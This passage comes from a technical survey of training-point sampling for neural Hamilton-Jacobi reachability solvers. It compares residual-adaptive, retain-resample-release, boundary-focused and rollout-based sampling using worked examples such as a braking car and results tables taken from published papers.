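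The first term averages 1, so the formula is a mixture in which a fraction c/(1 + c) of the points are drawn uniformly and the rest with probability proportional to |r|ᵏ. With c = 1, half the points are drawn uniformly, so no region gets less than half its uniform share. The four candidates have a mean residual of 0.25, so their weights at k = c = 1 are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The last point is therefore drawn with probability 3.8/8 = 0.475.

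| Sampling | Probability of drawing the last point | Its share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| k = 1, c = 1 | 0.475 | 0.86 |
| k = 1, c = 0 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| k = 2, c = 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The right-hand column assumes a squared loss and residuals that are equally sensitive to the network's weights. In this case, the worst point contributes 70% of the gradient even under uniform sampling, because squaring residuals already emphasises large ones.

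*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) implements RAD by drawing a pool of uniform candidates and choosing a batch from it without replacement. The pool has to be much larger than the batch, since choosing four points from a pool of four returns all of them whatever their weights. It also has to include points where the equation is violated, so the 3/q rule applies to the size of the pool.

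Estimates of the extra computation differ. *RL-PINNs* (2025) puts it at three to five times the training time, because the network retrains after each of several rounds. Park and Tu, who kept the total number of collocation points the same, measured increases of 11% on a quadrotor problem and 71% on a small pursuit game.

### The loss that the weighting reduces

Changing where the points fall also changes what the network learns to minimise. With c = 0, the density is |r|ᵏ/Z, where Z is the integral of |r|ᵏ, and the expected squared loss is the integral of |r|ᵏ r²/Z. During a training step the points stay where they are, so only r² responds to the network's weights θ. The gradient is

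(2/Z) ∫ |r|ᵏ r ∇r dx,

where ∇r is the gradient of the residual with respect to θ. The gradient of ∫ |r|ᵏ⁺² dx is (k + 2) ∫ |r|ᵏ r ∇r dx, which contains the same integral. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction, and each small step of RAD reduces the integral of |r|ᵏ⁺². With c above zero, the step reduces a weighted sum of that integral and the ordinary squared loss.

Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding relation between the two losses in *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling*. They warn that minimising one loss is not the same as minimising the other, because Z also depends on θ. If the points are held fixed, Z affects only the length of the step.

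DeepReach reduces the absolute residual instead of its square, which lowers the exponent by one. Residual-proportional sampling with an absolute loss thus has the same aim as uniform sampling with a squared loss, so some of the effect of RAD is available by changing one line of the loss function. (Importance sampling, by contrast, divides each point's loss by its density. This leaves the aim unchanged and only reduces the noise in the estimate.)

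As k grows, training approaches worst-case training. The usual way to show this is with the Lᵖ norm of the residual, the p-th root of the mean of |r|ᵖ. For the four candidates, this norm is 0.36 at p = 2, 0.50 at p = 4 and 0.64 at p = 16, and it approaches the maximum |r|, 0.7, as p grows. Solanki and colleagues' bound on the error in the learned value also uses this maximum.

### Training on the worst points

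The case for the maximum is strongest in high-dimensional problems. In nine dimensions, a region that spans a tenth of every axis contains a billionth of the volume. If the residual is 1 inside that region and 0 elsewhere, the L² norm is only 0.00003, so the solution looks accurate, while the L¹⁸ norm is 0.32. To stop the norm from shrinking as dimensions are added, p has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

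Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, proved a result of this kind for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, which describe a single controller in a system with random noise. In their example with n state variables, for any p up to n/4, a function can match the terminal condition exactly, have an arbitrarily small Lᵖ residual, and still be arbitrarily far from the true solution. For a broad class of these equations, a small loss guarantees a small error if p is large enough, and the required p grows roughly in proportion to n. The theorems cover equations with a second-derivative term that comes from the noise. The reachability equation has no such term, so the theorems support the same choice there only by analogy.

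Their training method alternates between searching for points with large errors and training the network on them. It draws 100 random points in the domain and 100 at the final time, then moves each one for 20 gradient steps to increase the squared residual or terminal error. This search is the gradient search of the previous section with the residual as its target. The method then updates the network to reduce the loss at the resulting points. On a control problem with 100 state variables, the relative error in the value fell from 3.47% with ordinary training to 0.27%. With 250 variables, it fell from 6.74% to 0.95%. The gradient of the value, which determines the controller, also improved. The combined error in value and gradient fell from 11.3% to 2.2% in the 100-variable problem.

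Raising the exponent alone did not work. Minimising the L⁴ loss on uniform points gave an error of 2.42%, but L⁸ gave 54% and L¹⁶ gave 113%. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such losses. With 100 random points and an exponent of 16, one or two points probably supply nearly all the gradient, so each step depends heavily on which points happen to be drawn. The search, by contrast, finds a large residual from every starting point.

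The search needs tuning. Results were best when the number of steps multiplied by the step size was 1. With 20 steps, increasing the step size from 0.05 to 0.2 gave an error of 8.8%, which was worse than with no search.

Daw and colleagues had much less success with a cruder version, which trains only on the points with the largest residuals in a dense pool. They warn that training can then oscillate, correcting one residual peak while the solution gets worse elsewhere. Local searches from scattered starting points are less prone to this because they end at many different peaks.

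### Kinks keep attracting points

The control problem in those tests has a smooth solution, but reachability value functions often have kinks. When they do, a smooth network cannot make the largest residual small.

A puck moves in a corridor with walls at x = −1 and x = 1. A disturbance can push it in either direction at up to 1 metre per second, and the controller cannot affect its motion. The margin is l = 1 − |x|. With τ seconds remaining, the true value is V = 1 − |x| − τ, which has a kink at the centre. Away from the centre, the equation holds exactly because ∂V/∂t = 1 and H = −|∂V/∂x| = −1.

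A smooth network has to round off the kink. At the top of the rounded peak its gradient is zero, so H is also zero. If the learned values are accurate, the peak must fall by about one metre for each extra second of remaining time, so ∂V/∂t is about 1 there and H does not cancel it. The other part of the variational inequality, l − V, is about τ. With half a second remaining, the residual at the peak is therefore about 0.5, however closely the network follows the true function. More training narrows the region where the residual is high but does not reduce the maximum residual.

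RAD draws more points near the centre, where the residual is high. Suppose that, half a second before the end, a band around the centre contains 1% of the states and has a residual of 0.5, while the residual elsewhere is 0.01. With k = 1 and c = 0, the band gets a third of the points drawn at that time. With k = 2, it gets 96%. Its share increases as the rest of the function improves. Yet the band contains the safest states in the corridor, half a metre from being unsafe, and the rounding error there is tiny.

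The effect can be more useful at other kinks. If a vehicle can avoid an obstacle by turning left or right, the value function has a valley between the two choices. Rounding off the valley raises the learned value, and the residual there is negative, which pushes towards false-safe errors. Extra samples there are worthwhile if the valley lies near the boundary of the safe set. The residual's magnitude does not distinguish this case from the puck's.

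### Small residuals with wrong values

Errors carry over along trajectories, so a value can also be wrong where the residual is zero. The braking-car function was 0.025 too high at every speed above 0.5 metres per second, even though the residual there was zero. RAD handles this well at first, because with c = 0 it would put every point at low speeds, where the error starts.

Suppose training then corrects the low speeds. The learned value is now exact below 0.45 metres per second and still 0.025 too high above 0.55, with the error rising steadily in between. The residual is −0.25 inside this band and zero outside it. The band contains a tenth of the speeds up to 1 metre per second, and RAD with k = c = 1 gives it 55% of the points. To remove the remaining error, the band has to move up past the top speed and out of the domain. But the average absolute residual stays at 0.025 until the band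 reaches the edge. Extra points in the band make its residual easier to measure but do not indicate which way the band should move.

Daw and colleagues call this kind of obstruction propagation failure. The problem specifies the correct values only at the final time in reachability, and usually at the initial time in physics, so training has to carry them into the rest of the domain. If some regions settle on another solution of the equation first, the correct values stop at a narrow barrier with a high residual. *ProPINN* (2025) gives a simple example, the convection equation ∂u/∂t + 50 ∂u/∂x = 0, which moves a pattern along at constant speed. The zero function satisfies this equation exactly but violates the initial condition.

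Daw and colleagues trained networks on this equation at speeds of 10 and 50. The average loss fell steadily in both cases. At speed 10 the error in the solution fell too, but at speed 50 it hardly changed. Meanwhile the residuals became extremely uneven, with very high values in a small region near the initial time.

Residual-based sampling can make the solution worse if it picks regions in the wrong order. In *A Novel Adaptive Causal Sampling Method for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Guo, Wang and Hou (2022) trained a network to solve an equation that describes a mixture separating into two components. They split time into 20 slices and divided 1,000 points among them in proportion to their loss. Early in training, most points gathered near the end of the time range, where the values could not yet be right because the network had not learned the earlier ones. The loss fell to about 0.001,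 but the relative error was still 47%.

They then multiplied each slice's share by a causal weight,

wᵢ = exp(−ε × total loss of all earlier slices),

which stays near zero until the earlier slices have small losses. The error fell to 0.7%. Uniform points had done no better than residual-weighted ones, with an error of 46%, so the order in which the network learned the slices mattered more than the weighting. On a water-wave equation with 300 points, residual weighting did help by itself. It reduced the error from 37% to 13%, and the causal weight reduced it further to 6%.

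In reachability, the order runs backwards from the final time T. DeepReach's curriculum enforces this order by excluding times that are too early. A residual-based method that samples the whole time range no longer enforces it.

### Retaining points, and a stronger uniform baseline

Daw and colleagues' own method, retain-resample-release (R3), needs no pool of candidates. At each iteration it computes the mean absolute residual of the current points, keeps the points above the mean, and replaces the rest with new uniform samples. From the four points with residuals 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, it keeps the point with residual 0.7 and redraws the other three. Points accumulate where the residual stays high, and R3 drops them once training has reduced it.

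They compared it with other methods on the convection equation and on the Allen-Cahn equation, another model of separating materials. Each method used 1,000 points. The table gives the relative error in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Sampling method | Convection, speed 30 | Convection, speed 50 | Allen-Cahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, fixed | 107.5 | 108.7 | 69.4 |
| Uniform, redrawn every iteration | 1.4 | 56.9 | 0.8 |
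| Refinement | 2.7 | 43.1 | 25.1 |
| RAD | 1.9 | 64.1 | 0.8 |
| Largest residuals only | 41.2 | 75.8 | 1.7 |
| R3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

RAD has no advantage over uniform points redrawn at every iteration on any of the three problems, although every adaptive method looks impressive when compared with fixed uniform points. Refinement has a lower average than redrawing at speed 50, but its standard deviation is 29 percentage points. Redrawing is effective because later batches will sample a small region that one batch misses. DeepReach already redraws its points at every iteration, so comparisons with fixed points are weak evidence of how much residual weighting would improve it.

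Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPINN/PINO*, reduced the error on a fluid equation from 1.16% to 0.30% by switching to residual-adaptive points, with the same number of points. Their baseline used a fixed set of 256 interior points, so the improvement combines the effects of redrawing the points and weighting them by residual.

Fixed points sometimes work better than adaptive sampling if they are evenly spread. Florido, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Guiding Information for Adaptive Collocation Point Sampling in PINNs*, ran each test at least 20 times on the same type of fluid equation. Residual-based resampling was clearly better on the standard problem, which has a sharp front. Fixed, evenly spread points were better when the front was smoother and for one difficult starting condition on which every method did badly. The researchers suggest that fixed points may have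 done better on the smoother problem partly because those runs spent more of their training on a more precise optimiser. They conclude that no single approach is likely to be optimal.

The choice of sampling method matters more when there are fewer points. Daw and colleagues found little difference between the methods with more than 10,000 points, while R3 kept its errors low with as few as 100. Subramanian, Kirby and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Self-supervision Algorithms for Physics-informed Neural Networks*, also saw the largest gains with few points and sharp features. Their method starts each training cycle with uniform points and gradually replaces them with adaptive ones. Adaptive sampling may still help DeepReach despite its much larger batches, because those tests had at most two dimensions and the same number of points is far sparser in nine.

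### What the guarantees cover

R3 provably concentrates on the worst points when the residual is a fixed function that does not change too abruptly, in the sense that the average residual of the retained points approaches the maximum over the domain. Some uniform points always remain, because at least one point is always at or below the mean. Neither result guarantees that the network will reduce the residual at the worst points or reach the correct solution. R3 also decides which points to drop by comparing their residuals with the mean, so it drops a point with a large residual if the mean is even larger.

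Caradot, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, note that residual-based methods generally have no proven advantage over uniform sampling. The training loss approximates an integral by a finite sum, and the trapezoid rule is inaccurate where the function curves sharply. So they divide the domain into intervals and give each one trapezoids in proportion to the square root of the largest second derivative inside it. In one dimension, the resulting error bound is never worse than the bound for equal spacing, apart from rounding. With 25 trapezoids on one oscillating function, the error fell from 15.3% to 5.5%.

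The theorem concerns the accuracy of the integral. Even a perfectly measured loss can be large, or it can be small while the values are wrong. The proof does not extend to two dimensions, and the training method draws random points from a density based on second derivatives instead of applying the trapezoid rule.

Caradot and colleagues tested four sampling criteria in the RAD procedure: uniform, the size of the residual loss, its first derivative and its second derivative. The second derivative gave the fastest convergence on a cooling law and a two-dimensional Poisson equation. On a model of flow through a porous material, the residual loss gave faster convergence at first. The solution there has a long plateau where the second derivative is small, so the second-derivative criterion placed few points on it and errors remained. A reachability problem with seven state variables and time would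 require computing 36 distinct second derivatives at each candidate point.

### Tests on reachability problems

Park and Tu compared uniform sampling with RAD at k = c = 1 on five reachability problems, using three random seeds for each. Both were baselines for their own method, which samples along simulated trajectories. Their main measure of accuracy is intersection over union, which equals 1 when the states that the network classifies as safe are exactly those that the learned controller keeps safe in simulation. It is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in either.

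| Problem | State variables | Match, uniform | Match, RAD | Kept safe, uniform (%) | Kept safe, RAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.827 | 0.851 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Pursuit game | 3 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0.701 | 0.417 | 66.8 | 40.2 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.910 | 0.896 | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| One variable driving 39 others | 40 | 0 | 0 | 38.8 | 23.2 |

The table hardly supports Park and Tu's description of RAD as some improvement on uniform sampling. The drone's gain of 0.024 is far smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which is above 0.2 for both methods. RAD scores lower on the next three problems, and on the car the difference is much too large to be noise. In the 40-variable system, neither network identifies any of the states that its controller keeps safe. The average error in the learned value is also higher with RAD on all three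 problems with a known solution, but the difference is clearly larger than the variation between seeds only in the 40-variable system.

The learned value function determines the actions of the controller and, in the pursuit game, its opponent, so the match has the weaknesses that the previous section describes for rollouts.

Park and Tu's "precision" score is actually recall, the share of states kept safe in simulation that the network also classifies as safe. Combining it with the other averages gives rough estimates for the car. The learned safe set contained about 48% of all states with uniform sampling and 17% with RAD. With both methods, about 0.4% of all states were in the learned safe set but failed in simulation. RAD therefore lost most of the usable safe set without removing these failures. In the pursuit game, the same calculation shows that such failures rose from about 2.8% of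 all states with uniform sampling to 4.0% with RAD.

One possible cause is in the car's equations of motion. Above 0.5 metres per second, some terms are proportional to 1/v², so they are 256 times larger at 0.5 than at the top speed of 8. The residual multiplies the gradient of the value by the rate at which the car's state changes, so a small error in the gradient can produce a large residual at low speeds. RAD would then place many points there whether or not the value was seriously wrong.

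Another possible explanation is the lack of a curriculum. Park and Tu trained both baselines on the whole time range from the start, so RAD could concentrate points at early times before the network had learned the later values they depend on. Guo and colleagues corrected this failure with causal weights. Drawing residual-weighted points only from DeepReach's current time window might avoid it, as might using R3 with a causal weight, but Park and Tu's comparison includes neither.

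## Sampling near the boundary of the safe set

Residual-based sampling can put most of its points where errors do no harm, as it does around the kink in the puck's corridor. An error in the learned value changes whether a state counts as safe only if the error is larger than the true value's distance from zero. At 1 metre per second, the braking car's function p − 0.4v² is too high by 0.1, which makes an unsafe state look safe at p = 0.45 but doesn't change whether the state at p = 0.9 counts as safe. Several methods therefore concentrate training points near the boundary of the safe set, where the value is zero.

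A safety filter also intervenes near the boundary. The one that Yang and colleagues describe substitutes the safe action only when the ordinary controller's action would take the next state out of the learned safe set. When the braking car coasts for a tenth of a second, its value falls by at most 0.1. With that time step and an ordinary controller that never accelerates, the filter does not intervene at values above 0.1. The safe action comes from the gradient of the learned value, which is perpendicular to the boundary, so a dent in the boundary also produces wrong actions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress this effect on actions in *Contract2Reach*.

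Some filters act earlier. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues let the value fall no faster than γ times its current level. They set γ to 0.1 in a test on a real car, so at a value of 1 metre the filter let the value fall by at most 10 centimetres per second. Such a filter also needs accurate values and gradients well inside the safe set.

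### What concentrating on the boundary saves

If a flat boundary at x₁ = 0.5 separates safe states from unsafe ones in an n-dimensional unit cube, the states within 0.05 of the boundary form a slab 0.1 thick. The slab holds 10% of the cube's volume, and so about 10% of uniform samples, for any n.

Uniform sampling therefore reaches the slab easily but covers it thinly in high dimensions. The boundary has n − 1 dimensions, and a spacing of 0.1 requires ten points along each. That makes 10 points for n = 2, 100,000 for n = 6 and 10¹² for n = 13. Covering the whole cube at the same spacing takes ten times as many points.

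In 13 dimensions, 650 million of DeepReach's 6.5 billion training points would fall in the slab, equivalent to 5.4 points along each direction of the boundary. Moving all 6.5 billion into the slab would raise this only to 6.6. In two dimensions, the same tenfold concentration makes the points ten times denser along the boundary. By this measure, boundary sampling helps least in high-dimensional systems, which are the ones that most need neural solvers, and the network still has to interpolate across large gaps.

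The flat boundary is a favourable case for uniform sampling. Lee and colleagues also study a system in which one variable drives 39 others, all between −1 and 1, and the aim is to reach a target set. A state is in the target if the square of the first variable plus the average square of the others is below 0.0625. For uniformly drawn states, that average alone is almost always close to 1/3, so practically no samples land near the target. Lee and colleagues therefore choose the states at the final time so that their margins are evenly spread.

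### Finding points on the learned boundary

Rejection sampling, the simplest method, draws states uniformly and keeps those whose learned value is within a fixed tolerance of zero. In the cube above, if the value equals the distance to the boundary and the tolerance is 0.05, one state in ten passes, so each accepted point takes ten network evaluations on average. The band of accepted states is wider where the value function is shallow than where it is steep, so more points collect along the shallow stretches.

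*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses a similar belt around the zero level of a learned barrier function, because sampled points almost never lie exactly on that level. The training points come from a grid, which has 256 × 256 points in one example with two state variables.

Another method moves random states onto the boundary. A Newton step for a learned function W is

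x_new = x − W(x) ∇W(x) / |∇W(x)|².

If the learned value function is W = p − 0.4v², a car at p = 0.7 and v = 0.5 has a value of 0.6. One step moves this point to p = 0.183 and v = 0.707, where the value is −0.017, and a second step brings the value within 0.0001 of zero. Liu and colleagues instead use many small steps of fixed size.

Liu and colleagues also need points spread evenly over the boundary to start their search for counterexamples. They pick a state inside the learned safe set, draw a second state from a very narrow Gaussian around it, and keep the point where the line between them crosses the boundary. Most pairs lie on the same side of the boundary and give no crossing point, which helps explain why large batches took so long.

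Lee and colleagues find boundary points by bisection. They group states from recent rollouts by the sign of the learned value and draw line segments between pairs with opposite signs. They then halve each segment repeatedly, keeping the half whose ends still differ in sign. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the segment's original length, without using gradients or the equations of motion. They repeat this every 500 iterations as the boundary moves.

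They compared the result with DeepReach and the method in Feng, Qiu and Bansal's *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, which adds training labels from optimised simulations. On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, 0.24% of the states that the network classified as safe failed in simulation, compared with 3.71% for DeepReach and 0.14% for Feng and colleagues' method.

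For the 40-variable system, Lee and colleagues also compared the learned boundaries with a nearly exact solution on 100 two-dimensional slices. Feng and colleagues' method had the better overall match, 0.983 against 0.963, but it produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of the slices, against 27% for *Contract2Reach*. The slices make up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so these errors barely affect volume-based measures, and it is unclear how often a controller would encounter them.

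The experiments do not isolate the effect of the boundary points. *Contract2Reach* also differs from DeepReach in its loss and its training targets. On a small vertical drone problem, it had the best match of all the methods without using any boundary points.

Boundary states can also serve as starting points for training a controller. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022) describes a driving policy whose later training occasionally starts from the boundary of a learned barrier function.

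### Weighting the loss

A solver can still sample points uniformly but give more weight to those near the boundary. For example, a weight of exp(−W²/2w²) is 1 on the learned boundary and about 0.01 where the learned value W is 3w. On average, this has the same effect as drawing points with a density proportional to the weight, but it is less efficient because most points get little weight. In the unit cube with w = 0.05, the average weight is 0.13.

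The solver has to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient of the loss. Otherwise, the network can lower its loss by moving values away from zero without satisfying the equation any better.

Feng and colleagues do roughly the opposite in their final training stage. If a state has a positive learned value but a negative label, they multiply its error by 100 times the learned value. A false-safe state with a learned value of 0.3 gets 30 times the usual weight, and one with a value of 0.005 gets half. This weighting targets the most serious errors and tolerates small misplacements of the boundary.

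Without this stage, the share of the state space that a statistical test could verify as safe fell from 76.1% to 66.5% for a racing car, but only from 93.7% to 93.2% for a quadrotor. The stage also uses a lower learning rate, so the weighting may not account for all of the difference.

### Choosing points by uncertainty

Level-set active learning addresses a related problem: finding where a function that is slow to evaluate exceeds a threshold, with as few evaluations as possible. It usually fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at every point. The best point to evaluate next is one where μ and σ leave it uncertain whether the function exceeds the threshold.

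*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) measures confidence as the difference between the probabilities that a point lies on each side of the threshold, and picks the point where confidence is lowest. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes an older rule that picks the point with the greatest ambiguity. For a threshold of zero, ambiguity is β^½ σ − |μ|, where β sets the width of the confidence interval. The table compares three states, with β^½ = 2.

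| State | Mean | Standard deviation | Confidence | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

Both rules choose B. Sampling closest to the predicted boundary would choose A, whose sign is already fairly certain, and sampling by uncertainty alone would choose C. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) draws β at random in each round from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. In about 7% of rounds, β is large enough that the method chooses C, so it sometimes samples uncertain states far from the predicted boundary.

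These rules suit solvers that must compute each label, such as Feng and colleagues' method, better than those that only evaluate a residual. A single value network also doesn't provide a standard deviation, though disagreement between several networks could be used instead. Exact Gaussian processes become slow beyond a few thousand observations because their computation grows with the cube of the number of observations.

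### Generating points on the true boundary

All the methods so far depend on a learned function. Dallas and colleagues instead compute trajectories that only just avoid failure, using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that any optimal trajectory satisfies. Besides the state, these conditions involve a vector λ, the costate, which measures how much a small change in the state would affect the final margin. The method has three steps.

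1. Starting from random states, use gradient descent to find points on the edge of the failure set where even the best control can only just stop the margin from falling. At such a point l = 0, λ = ∇l and λ · f = 0.
2. From each point, integrate the state and the costate backwards in time, with dx/dt = f and dλ/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀλ. At every moment, use the control that maximises λ · f.
3. Add the states along these trajectories to the training points.

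For the braking car, l = p, so the final costate is (1, 0) and λ · f = −v. The car must therefore be at rest when it touches the wall. At s seconds before it touches the wall, the costate is (1, −s), full braking maximises λ · f, and the car has v = s and p = s²/2. The trajectory follows the true boundary, p = v²/2, and the costate (1, −v) is the gradient of the true value function.

Dallas and colleagues tested this on a racing car with eight state variables. They drew 60% of the training points from these trajectories, shifted sideways by up to 10 centimetres, and 40% from inside the safe set. The baseline drew its 60% uniformly around the boundary. After 30,000 epochs, the failure rate with a two-layer network was 30%, compared with 66% for the baseline. With three layers, it was 45%, compared with 50%. The gap narrowed with longer training.

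The learned safe sets also matched the reference better. With two layers, the intersection over union was 0.70 instead of 0.40 after 30,000 epochs, and 0.74 instead of 0.57 after 70,000. With three layers and 70,000 epochs, it was 0.75 instead of 0.72. The reference was a larger DeepReach network, since no exact solution exists. Both sets of points were concentrated at a boundary, so the experiment shows that the choice of boundary points matters but doesn't measure how much boundary sampling improves on uniform sampling.

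The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A trajectory that grazes one obstacle may run into another, and part of it then lies inside the unsafe set. The derivation also leaves out disturbances and assumes the edge of the failure set is smooth where the trajectory touches it.

Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, use a simpler source of known boundary points, the edges of obstacles. They trained a barrier function for a quadrotor for 100 epochs without these points, then 250 with them. The trained function was wrongly positive at only 0.084% of test states inside obstacles, but the condition on its rate of change failed at 1.1% of states. They did not train a version without the extra points for comparison. Obstacle edges mark the boundary of the failure set, and for a moving vehicle the boundary of the safe set is further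 out.

### An obstacle the network has missed

Sampling at the learned boundary is circular, because the network's errors determine where samples are taken to find those errors. Suppose a barrier 10 centimetres thick stands in front of the braking car's wall, between p = 0.6 and p = 0.7. A car beyond the barrier must stop before reaching it, so it is unsafe if p is at most 0.7 + v²/2. The network has learned p − 0.5v², which is exactly right for the wall but does not account for the barrier.

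Every state that is unsafe because of the barrier has p of at least 0.6, so its learned value is at least 0.1. Rejection sampling with a tolerance of 0.05 discards all these states. Newton steps move them towards the wall's boundary, where p is at most 0.5. Bisection finds no change of sign among them. If distances range up to 2 metres, these states make up 13% of the state space, and a uniform sample of about 20 points would probably include one. Training only on points at the learned boundary could continue indefinitely without including any.

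In this example the margin l reveals the mistake, because the true value can never exceed l. Taking the minimum of the learned value and l makes the result negative inside the barrier and creates a new boundary around it. Sampling near this boundary would show that cars moving towards the barrier leave the learned safe set. Lee and colleagues cap their training targets at l in the safety problems. Yang and colleagues follow the gradient of l to search for failure states, so their search can also find the barrier.

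For a converged value function without disturbances, these two checks would be enough if they were exhaustive. But checking the whole boundary is subject to the covering problem, and a thin obstacle in many dimensions is also hard to find.

Boundary sampling also misses safe regions inside the learned unsafe set, and no cap on the value reveals them. On the 40-variable system, *Contract2Reach* with low learning rates missed narrow strips of states that could reach the target. Such strips have no learned boundary, so boundary sampling places no points there. But higher learning rates recovered most of them, so the sampling was not the only cause.

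### How many uniform points to add

The usual remedy is to mix in uniform points. For their two larger systems, Lee and colleagues start 42% of their rollouts at boundary points, 28% at states from earlier rollouts and 30% at uniform points. Dallas and colleagues draw 40% of their points away from the boundary, all from inside the safe set. Liu and colleagues train against exits only on the boundary, and use 250 states from the whole domain for a separate loss term that enlarges the safe set. None of these groups reports how results change with the share of uniform points, so their figures are design choices that don't show how many uniform points are needed.

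The 3/q rule gives a minimum number of uniform points. If 30% of DeepReach's 65,000 points per iteration were uniform, that would be 19,500 points, enough to hit any region larger than one state in 6,500 with 95% probability. In 13 dimensions, a region that spans a fifth of every axis holds less than one state in a billion. All 100,000 iterations would place only one or two uniform points in it, far too few to correct the network there. Uniform points therefore protect against missing large regions, such as the barrier, but not small ones in high dimensions.

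### Boundary values depend on other values

The boundary also moves with time. For the car at 1 metre per second, it is at p = 0.22 with a quarter of a second remaining, at 0.375 with half a second and at 0.5 with a full second. Since values at long horizons depend on those at short ones, a sampler has to follow the boundary through these positions, and the order in which it does so can matter a lot. In Feng and colleagues' results, removing the time curriculum reduced the verified share of the state space from 93.7% to zero for the quadrotor and from 76.1% to zero for the racing car, though only from 24.6% to 23.5% for a vertical drone.

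Learned values deep inside the unsafe set can also affect the computed boundary. Without disturbances, no control can take a car from the true boundary to a state with a positive true value without passing through the failure set, because the starting state would then have a positive value too. Overestimating the values of safe states therefore does not affect the correct boundary. But the solver uses the best of all controls, so a single unsafe state with a positive learned value can make the computed boundary wrong.

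Suppose the network gives a value of +0.1 to states around p = 0.2 and v = 0.9, where the true value is −0.205. A car at p = 0.405 and v = 0.9 is on the true boundary, and full braking keeps its value at zero. Coasting for 0.23 seconds takes it to the misjudged states, so coasting appears better and the boundary state also gets a value of +0.1. If the network had instead given those states a value of −0.02, the error of 0.185 would have been harmless because braking would still have looked better.

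*Contract2Reach* is exposed to such errors because it computes each value from the values of neighbouring states and later times. On its two larger systems, it therefore calculates a second target from a rollout and trains on the lower target. In the car example, a rollout that enters the misjudged region hits the wall within half a second of its start, whatever the controller does next. A half-second rollout would correct the value, but one that stopped inside the region would not. Lee and colleagues use rollouts of up to 0.4 seconds on the quadrotor and 0.2 seconds on the 40-variable system.

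## Sampling along simulated trajectories and learning from their outcomes

Errors in a learned value function build up along trajectories, so several solvers simulate trajectories during training. Steer2Reach uses the simulated trajectories only to decide where to evaluate the residual. MPC-guided DeepReach and the methods that followed it also train the network to predict each simulation's outcome.

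### Collocation points along rollouts

Park and Tu designed Steer2Reach as a small change to ordinary residual training. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Draw 512 starting states uniformly and set the time to 0.
2. Simulate each of them up to time T in 50 steps, using the control and disturbance that the gradient of the current learned value function selects, with a little noise at every step.
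3. Take a random batch of the roughly 26,000 visited states, usually 4,096, and adjust the network to reduce the squared residual there.

A simulation step of length Δt is

x_next = x + f(x, u, d) Δt + σ √Δt ξ,

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Park and Tu set σ to 0.01 in their main tests, so over one second the noise alone shifts each state variable by only about 0.01. Most of the variety in the rollouts therefore comes from the starting states. Tuning the noise reduced the error, but the best level differed widely between problems.

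The visited states depend on the network's weights, so training could lower the loss by steering rollouts away from states with large residuals. Steer2Reach prevents this by treating the visited states as constants when it computes the gradient. This changes little in practice, because the best control is usually at one of its limits and a small change in the weights rarely switches it to the other. Park and Tu also tried smoothing the controls so that gradients could pass through the rollout, but training became unstable. Even with the gradient blocked, the sampling distribution shifts whenever the network changes, which complicates any proof of convergence.

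Jang and Xiao's theorem gives a reason to expect these points to be useful, at least when there is no disturbance. By the theorem, the negative residuals that account for an overestimated value lie along the learned controller's trajectory, which is where Steer2Reach evaluates the residual. Steer2Reach also meets the theorem's condition that the learned value never exceeds l, because it computes the value as l(x) minus (T − t) times a nonnegative network output.

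Rollouts are less likely to reach states whose learned values are too low. Without a disturbance, the controller heads for states with high learned values, so it tends to visit overvalued states and avoid undervalued ones. If the network undervalues an escape route at some later time, few rollouts will pass through it at that time, so they will provide little data to correct the error.

Park and Tu compared Steer2Reach with MPC-guided DeepReach on the five problems they had used to test residual-based sampling. The match again measures how closely the learned safe set agrees with the set of states that the method's own controller keeps safe. Where the true values are known, the relative error compares the learned values with them at random states.

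| Problem | Match, Steer2Reach | Match, MPC-guided | Kept safe, Steer2Reach (%) | Kept safe, MPC-guided (%) | Relative error, Steer2Reach | Relative error, MPC-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0.975 | 0.969 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 0.050 | 0.102 |
| Pursuit game | 0.985 | 0.991 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Racing car | 0.736 | 0.960 | 71.9 | 82.1 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 0.954 | 0.988 | 92.4 | 94.6 | – | – |
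| One variable driving 39 others | 0.988 | 0.983 | 39.9 | 39.7 | 0.098 | 0.568 |

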